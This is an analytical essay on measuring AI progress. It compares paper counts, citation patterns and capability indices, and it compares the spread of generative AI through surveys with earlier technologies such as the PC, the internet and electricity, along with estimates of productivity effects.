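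Clancy's *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* describes a 2020 study of machine learning by Tamay Besiroglu, which measured research effort by the number of publishing authors. That number rose without a visible increase in the rate of progress on benchmarks. By METR's more recent measure, however, progress per paper has increased, even when progress is defined in percentage terms. Task lengths have grown 2.2 times as fast since 2024 as their average since 2019, while the annual number of papers rises by only about half in five years at Stanford HAI's rate. Larger investments in computing, which paper counts don't capture, are a likely reason.

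### Slower turnover in large fields

A growing literature might also slow progress by making new ideas harder to notice. Chu and Evans (2021) argue in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* that overloaded readers and reviewers judge new work by its relation to papers they already know, and that many new ideas arriving at once compete for attention before any of them can spread.

The study tested the idea on 90 million papers published between 1960 and 2014 in 241 subjects, including AI. In electrical engineering, citations became much more concentrated as the subject grew.

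| Papers published in the year | Citations to the top 1% of papers | Citations to the bottom 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 8.6% | 43.7% |
| 50,000 | 11.9% | Slightly above 20% |
| 100,000 | 16.7% | Slightly above 20% |

The list of most-cited papers also changed less in larger fields. Chu and Evans ranked each subject's 50 most-cited papers and measured the correlation between one year's ranking and the next, where 1 means the order stays the same. The predicted correlation was 0.25 for a field with 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 for one with 100,000.

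New papers were also less disruptive in larger fields. A paper counts as disruptive if later authors tend to cite it without also citing the earlier work it drew on. In fields with 1,000 papers a year, 49% of papers were disruptive, compared with 13% in fields with 100,000.

The age of a field is the main alternative explanation, since fields tend to grow as they get older, and an old field may have settled on its most useful ideas. In *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, Chu and Evans compare years within the same subject and adjust for the calendar year. They find that a tenfold rise in papers raises the correlation by 0.09, about as much as 15 years of ageing. The unadjusted figures imply an increase of about 0.25 for the same growth in papers.

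Stanford HAI's count of AI papers rose 2.5-fold from 2013 to 2024. By the adjusted estimate, that growth would raise the correlation by less than 0.04, while eleven years of ageing would raise it by 0.07. These figures are rough because Chu and Evans used a different database and their data end in 2014.

Progress can also continue while the most-cited papers stay the same. Chu and Evans themselves give the example of molecular biology, where an article describing a method for measuring protein has been the most cited every year since 1982. Yet hardly anyone would call the field stagnant. Citations to a standard method show that people still use it, and they may do so to discover new things.

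AI research is a large field, yet it redirected much of its effort within three years. Khanbayov and Kurban found fewer than 340 papers a year with a language-model keyword at five leading conferences up to 2022, 944 in 2023 and 3,720 in 2025. This doesn't directly contradict Chu and Evans, since thousands of papers on a new topic can all cite the same few earlier works.

### Index points and task lengths

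The Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of many benchmarks into a single score for each AI model. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. According to Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, five points above the previous record, held by GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched the new record later that month.

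It is tempting to convert 14 points into a percentage. Compared with a score of 174, it is 8%, almost the same as the annual growth in AI papers. But the zero point of such an index is a convention, like zero on the Celsius scale, and moving it changes the percentage:

| Change to every score | Record score | 14 points as a percentage of the record |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract 100 | 74 | 19% |
| None | 174 | 8% |
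| Add 100 | 274 | 5% |

All three versions rank the models identically and show the same differences between them, so neither the percentage nor a doubling time for the index is meaningful. Percentage growth in the number of papers is meaningful because a count has a true zero, but papers can't be converted into index points.

METR's time horizons also have a true zero, and they double. But comparing their doubling time with that of papers doesn't show how much progress a paper brings, because some doublings of task length may be harder to achieve than others. The dispute over whether these horizons follow a sigmoid doesn't address their relation to paper counts either.

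What one can compare is the timing of changes in growth. If more papers caused faster progress, growth in papers would usually pick up first, and growth in capability some time later. The recent changes are as follows:

| Measure | When growth changed | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science papers on arXiv | Mid-2022 | Faster |
| METR's time horizons | Around 2023–2024 | Faster |
| AI papers in Stanford HAI's count | 2024 | Slower |
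| Epoch Capabilities Index | After October 2025 | Faster |
| Papers outside computer science on arXiv | December 2025 to February 2026 | Faster |

The number of computer science papers rose in 2022, before time horizons began growing faster, as the argument requires. However, growth in Stanford HAI's count slowed before growth in the capabilities index sped up, although changes in the catalogue may explain that slowdown. The number of papers outside computer science rose just after companies released agents that could work on long tasks, which suggests that better AI was producing more papers. The timing can't show which caused which, because there are so few changes to compare and because money and public interest affect both papers and capability.

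### Who publishes and who builds leading models

Papers and leading AI models come mostly from different organisations. Stanford HAI reports the shares for each. For models, it uses Epoch AI's list of notable models, which are selected for reasons such as technical advances, historical importance or high citation rates.

| Sector | AI papers, 2024 | Notable AI models, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Academia | 68.1% | 1.1% |
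| Industry | 11.5% | 91.6% |
| Government, non-profits and others | 20.4% | 2.1% |
| Industry and academia together | – | 5.3% |

The shares for papers exclude papers whose authors have no known affiliation. Of the 95 models, 87 came from industry and one from academia. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba together released 42.

The total number of AI papers would therefore change little if the companies that build leading models published more or less. If industry had published nothing in 2024, the total would have been about 11.5% lower, a drop equal to less than a year and a half of normal growth. Universities could also publish thousands more papers without affecting the next leading model.

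Companies also disclose little about how they build their models. Developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models in 2025 and made it open source for only four. They released several of the largest models without details of size, training data or training time. Undisclosed work can advance AI considerably without adding to the paper count.

Industry's share of the 100 most-cited AI papers also fell, from 19 papers in 2022 to six in 2024, while its share of notable models rose. Citations to the newest papers are still accumulating, so the 2024 list may change.

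The number of notable models doesn't follow the number of papers either. It fell from 119 in 2023 to 95 in 2025, although AI papers kept increasing in 2024 and arXiv submissions rose in 2025. This drop doesn't necessarily mean that progress slowed, because each new model can be a larger advance and Epoch AI may later add older models to its count.

Companies use methods that university researchers publish, and they hire people trained at universities, so academic papers can contribute to a model that lists no academic authors. That contribution may take years, and it depends much more on a few useful results than on the total number of papers.

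### Papers as a measure of research effort

Paper counts are a better measure of research effort than of what the research achieves. Clancy cites evidence that papers per author stayed stable during the 20th century and have risen only slightly since, so counts roughly tracked the number of researchers. Bloom and colleagues also measured effort by the number of articles in their study of medicine, and compared it with years of life saved.

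A paper count can help explain progress when it is used as a measure of research effort. If papers double while the rate of improvement in some benchmark stays the same, research productivity, or improvement per paper, has halved. If both double, productivity has stayed constant. Someone who used the paper count to measure progress itself would report a doubling in both cases.

Paper counts go back much further than AI benchmarks and let researchers compare countries, subjects and institutions. They are less reliable for recent years because using AI to write papers may have changed how much effort goes into each one.

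### Papers as an early signal of new topics

Counts of papers on individual topics can help identify which ones are about to grow. Khanbayov and Kurban tested a simple warning system on their five conferences. It flags a topic that meets all of four conditions:

- It first reached three papers a year within the previous three years.
- Its annual number of papers grew at least 2.5-fold in one of the two latest years.
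- It appeared at three or more of the five conferences.
- It had between five and 300 papers in the latest year.

They set the thresholds using data from 2017 to 2021, applied them to 223 topics in 2022, and checked which topics' annual paper counts at least tripled at some point from 2023 to 2025.

| Result in 2022 | Later tripled | Did not triple | Share that tripled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 19 | 52 | 27% |
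| Not flagged | 11 | 141 | 7% |
| All topics | 30 | 193 | 13.5% |

Topics the system flagged were nearly four times as likely to triple as the others, and it flagged 19 of the 30 topics that tripled, or 63%. But almost three quarters of the flagged topics did not triple. Federated learning, a way of training a model on data that stays on separate devices, was growing fast in 2022 but peaked at 2.5 times that year's count. The system missed interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally, because the topic was too old to count as new.

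A topic could also triple its paper count by raising its share of papers by only about a third, because the total number of papers at the five conferences rose 2.3-fold between 2022 and 2025. The test depended partly on later events. Its thresholds came from earlier data, but one of the five examples that motivated its conditions was 3D Gaussian splatting, a method of representing scenes that became a topic at these conferences only in 2024.

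In the 2025 data, 126 topics meet the same conditions, including AI agents, world models and reasoning. The system predicts which topics researchers will write about, and those papers can come after the advance they cover. Papers on reasoning rose from 47 in 2024 to 216 in 2025, but OpenAI had already released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024.

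## Surveys of AI use compared with earlier technologies

Surveys of AI use allow a more direct comparison with earlier technologies than paper counts do, because researchers can ask people or firms the same question about computers or the internet. The best-known result is from Stanford HAI's 2026 AI Index, which puts "population-level adoption" of generative AI at nearly 53% after three years on the mass market, a faster start than that of the personal computer (PC) or the internet.

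The population is narrower than that phrase suggests. According to a note under the chart, the figure comes from a survey of Americans aged 18 to 64, with each year's waves combined. In the same list of highlights, Stanford HAI cites a Microsoft estimate that puts US adoption at only 28.3%. Both figures are for 2025, so the two sources must define use or the population very differently. By Microsoft's measure, only the United Arab Emirates and Singapore had passed 50%.

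### How the American survey defines use

The 53% comes from the survey that Bick, Blandin and Deming introduced in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024) to compare AI with earlier technologies. A commercial company runs the survey online, and the researchers weight the answers to match the government's monthly employment survey. Employed people answer the question "Do you use Generative AI for your job?", which copies the wording of the government's question about computers. A second question covers use outside work, and anyone who says yes to either counts as a user.

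An online survey could attract people who are unusually comfortable with technology. To check for this bias, Bick and colleagues compared their online results with a Pew Research Center survey that recruited people by postal address. Pew found in February 2024 that 27% of adults under 65 had ever used ChatGPT. Bick and colleagues found 29% later that year, so the bias is probably small.

The order of the questions mattered more. The survey originally asked first whether people had heard of generative AI, and those who said no skipped the rest. In August 2025 the researchers randomly gave some respondents a version that asked about use first. Bick and colleagues report in their online appendix that 88.4% of this group had heard of generative AI, compared with 79.6% of those who got the original order. Some people may have said no to shorten the survey.

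The researchers then adjusted their 2024 results, which raised the share of users from about 40% to 45% and changed one of their conclusions. The first version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* found that AI had spread at work as fast as the PC, but the version published in 2026 finds that it spread faster.

With the adjustment, the main results are as follows:

| Wave | Use generative AI at all | Use it for work (employed people) |
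|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 44.6% | 33.3% |
| November 2024 | 46.3% | 31.0% |
| August 2025 | 54.6% | – |
| November 2025 | – | About 41% |
| August 2026 | 60.8% | 40.5% |

The 2025 figures come from *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025) and *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), and the 2026 figures come from Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*. Overall use rose by 10 percentage points in the first year and six in the second, while use at work hardly changed between November 2025 and August 2026.

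The tracker also claims that AI reached "similar levels of adoption at work (~44%)" in a third of the time PCs took. Harvard University gives a lower figure, 40.5%, for August 2026, so the claim may be based on an earlier survey wave.

### The launch date

A technology's measured adoption time depends on the start date chosen. Bick and colleagues, who chose their dates partly by asking ChatGPT, count from 1981 for computers, when IBM released its PC; from 1995 for the internet, when it opened to commercial traffic; and from 2022 for generative AI, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

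Other starting dates are defensible. Three popular home computers, including the Apple II, went on sale in 1977. Counting from then, computers took seven years instead of three to reach a quarter of workers, which makes AI look even faster. But AI could also be counted from 2020, when OpenAI first offered access to GPT-3, a predecessor of the model behind ChatGPT. AI would then have taken five years to reach 53%, while the internet reached a little over 40% in the same time.

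The logistic growth rate r does not depend on the launch date. Assuming a ceiling of 100% for each technology gives the following rates:

| Technology | Rise in adoption | Years taken | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet, US population | 20% to 60% | 5 | 0.36 |
| Generative AI, US adults under 65 | 44.6% to 60.8% | 2 | 0.33 |
| Electricity, US homes | 35% to 68% | 9 | 0.15 |
| Computers, US adults under 65 | 20% to 70% | 19 | 0.12 |

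Generative AI has spread about twice as fast as electricity did in the 1920s, but no faster than the internet did in its period of rapid growth. AI's lead over the internet therefore comes from its first two years, when it reached about 45% of adults, compared with 20% for the internet at the same stage.

AI's rate, r, also fell from 0.40 in the first of the two years to 0.25 in the second. On a logistic curve r stays constant, so the fall may mean that adoption will level off below 100%, or that the people who have not yet tried AI are slower to take up new technology.

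### Occasional and daily use

Surveys can count someone who asks a chatbot one question a month as an AI user, whereas a home with electricity uses it every day. According to the appendix by Bick and colleagues, 46.3% of adults under 65 used generative AI in November 2024: 8.9% had used it every day in the previous week, 29.3% had used it on some days, and 8.1% had not used it that week.

This matters a great deal for the comparison with electricity but less for the one with computers, because the government's question didn't ask how often people used computers either.

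Edelman's *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled* reports that, in polling by Epoch AI and Ipsos, the share of American adults using AI at least six days a week rose from 8% in March 2026 to 19% in August. By this stricter measure, AI took nearly four years to reach about a fifth of adults.

Differences in definition don't fully explain why estimates of less frequent use vary. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) found that 65% of adults had used a large language model in the past week in May 2026, up from 52% in early 2025. The tracker's estimate three months later was lower, at 60.8%, even though it counts any use rather than only use in the past week. Changes within one survey are therefore more reliable than differences between surveys.

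Some surveys also count households instead of people. USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* (2026) states that 57% of Americans have used AI tools, based on a Census Bureau question about whether anyone in the respondent's household had used AI in the past two months. A family of five could therefore count as users even if only one member had used AI. However, the household is the right unit for a comparison with homes that had electricity.

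### The cost of entry

To get electricity, households had to wire their homes, and many farmers also had to pay for a line. The first PC users had to buy expensive hardware, and internet users needed a modem and a subscription. By the time ChatGPT appeared, 96.8% of Americans aged 18 to 64 lived in a household with internet access, so most could try it for free on a device they already owned.

A family that bought a car in 1920 showed that it valued the car at hundreds of dollars, but opening a free web page shows very little about how much someone values it.

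To measure the value of AI, one study asked users how much money they would accept to give up all generative AI tools for a month. Stanford HAI reports that the median was $11.40 in early 2026, up from $3.40 a year earlier. The average was much higher, at $125, evidently because a minority of users value AI highly. Since AI tools keep improving, these answers may be a poor guide to the tools' value in a few years.

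### Workers and firms

Appel and colleagues report that 40% of American employees used AI at work in 2025, up from 20% in 2023, and call the speed of adoption unprecedented. Electricity took about seven years to spread from 20% to 40% of American homes. The AI figures come from the polling company Gallup, not from Anthropic's data on how people use its models.

Much of this use is occasional. TechSpot's *Use of AI in the workplace triples in two years* reports a later Gallup survey of more than 22,000 employed adults, in which almost half used AI at least a few times a year but only 12% used it every day. The share using AI at least a few times a year had somewhat more than doubled from 21% two years earlier, so the tripling in the title must refer to a different measure.

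Estimates for firms differ far more. The Census Bureau surveys firms every two weeks, and Allen puts the share using AI at about 18% at the end of 2025. Under the older wording, the share had grown by 68% in the year to September. In November, the bureau widened its question from the use of AI in "producing goods or services" to its use in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026). A firm that used a chatbot only for its accounts could answer no in October and yes in December, so growth rates that span the change are not meaningful.

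Two other sources give much higher shares. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product or service by September 2026. The data appear to come from Ramp, a corporate card provider whose customers may buy new software sooner than other firms do. Stanford HAI cites a survey by the consultancy McKinsey in which 88% of respondents said their organisation used AI in at least one function in 2025. Respondents were individuals around the world answering about their organisations, and the survey isn't designed to represent every small American firm.

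The 12 industrial innovations that Edwin Mansfield studied took an average of 7.8 years to reach half of the large firms in their industries. The payment data show that AI reached half of businesses less than four years after ChatGPT's release, but the Census survey showed it still far below half after three years.

The gap between 18% of firms and about 41% of workers using AI is easier to explain. Employees can use AI without their employer adopting it, and a count of firms gives a small firm the same weight as a large one. Suppose 90 firms have ten workers each and don't use AI, while ten firms have 500 workers each, half of whom use it. Then 10% of firms use AI, but 42% of workers do.

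On net, only 4% of firms expect to move from using no AI to using some over the next three years, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* If they are right, most of the growth in AI use will have to come from firms that already use it.

### From use to economic effect

In August 2026, 40.5% of workers used generative AI for their jobs, but they spent only 5.3% of all working hours using it. They estimated that it saved time equal to 2.1% of all working hours. If users work average hours, the saving can be split into two factors:

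time saved = share of workers using AI × share of hours each user saves

Each AI user saves about 5.2% of their work hours, or two hours in a 40-hour week. In late 2024, when about 32% of workers used AI, the time saved across all workers was 1.4% of total work hours. More than half of the increase in this total since then, measured on a logarithmic scale, came from additional users, and the rest came from larger savings per user.

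Use is also uneven among people doing similar work. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) describes adoption as "widespread but shallow", because AI has reached many occupations and tasks, but in most of them fewer than half of workers use it.

To estimate the effect on output, Bick and colleagues weighted each worker's time saving by pay. This raised the total saving for November 2024 from 1.4% to 2.1%, because higher-paid workers saved more. They then multiplied this by 0.57, labour's share of costs, to get a potential productivity gain of 1.2%. The calculation relies on workers' own estimates and on the assumption that they spend the time they save on more work of the same kind. It leaves out any gains from reorganising the work.

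Those were electricity's most important gains. The economic historian Paul David described the delay in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). In 1899, 17 years after Edison's Pearl Street station opened, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. They took about two more decades to supply half, and growth in factory productivity accelerated only in the 1920s.

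At first, factory owners replaced their steam engines with large electric motors and kept the shafts and belts that carried power to the machines. This saved some energy but left the work unchanged. Later they gave each machine its own motor, so they could arrange machines in the order of the work instead of around a central shaft. Getting the full benefit often required building a new factory, and owners had little reason to abandon an old one that still worked.

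Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, use three inventions to describe how a technology can affect productivity.

- The light bulb made work safer and easier to see. It raised output per hour while it spread, but once every workplace had it, growth returned to its earlier rate.
- The dynamo, which generates electricity, also led to further innovations such as the new factory layouts, and it kept improving. This type of invention can raise growth for much longer.
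- The microscope made research itself more productive, so it could speed up the arrival of other inventions.

The type of technology matters for growth. For example, if a light-bulb technology eventually raised output per hour by 4% and took ten years to spread, it would add about 0.4 percentage points a year to growth during those years and nothing afterwards. Researchers can't use a survey of users to distinguish it from a dynamo, because both may spread along the same curve.

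Baily and colleagues conclude that generative AI has the characteristics of both the dynamo and the microscope. They compare it to the dynamo because it is spreading widely, prompting further innovations and still improving, and to the microscope because of its uses in observation, analysis and communication in research. They also stress that economies have historically been slow to integrate such technologies.

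The gains from AI have been clearer in individual tasks than in company-wide earnings. In studies that Baily and colleagues cite, AI made call-centre workers 14% more productive and let programmers finish tasks almost 56% faster. Yet more than 80% of the firms using generative AI in a McKinsey survey saw no tangible effect on company-wide earnings, perhaps partly because few had reorganised their work around it. In 2025 the share of organisations using AI agents at scale was below 10% in nearly every business function, according to Stanford HAI.

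Reorganising around AI may take less than four decades, since companies can change software faster than they can replace factories. But a high adoption rate after three years is weak evidence of how far companies have reorganised.

### AI use and paper counts since 2022

The number of AI users grew faster than the number of AI papers after 2022. The share of American adults under 65 who used generative AI rose from almost zero to about 45% by late 2024. Stanford HAI's count of AI papers grew by 19.7% in 2023 and 6.3% in 2024.

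Since then, the number of users has grown more slowly while growth in arXiv submissions has sped up:

| Measure | Growth to 2025 | Growth to 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of US adults under 65 using generative AI (August) | 22% | 11% |
| All arXiv submissions (January–September) | 16.6% | 30.0% |
| Papers listed in arXiv's AI category (January–September) | 40.5% | 42.7% |

Frequency of use fits the recent paper counts better. The share of adults using AI nearly every day more than doubled between March and August 2026, while submissions to arXiv were accelerating. More capable agents could explain both, since they give people more reasons to use AI daily and help researchers write papers. However, the polling on near-daily use covers only five months, and researchers who post on arXiv are a tiny, unusual part of the population it samples.
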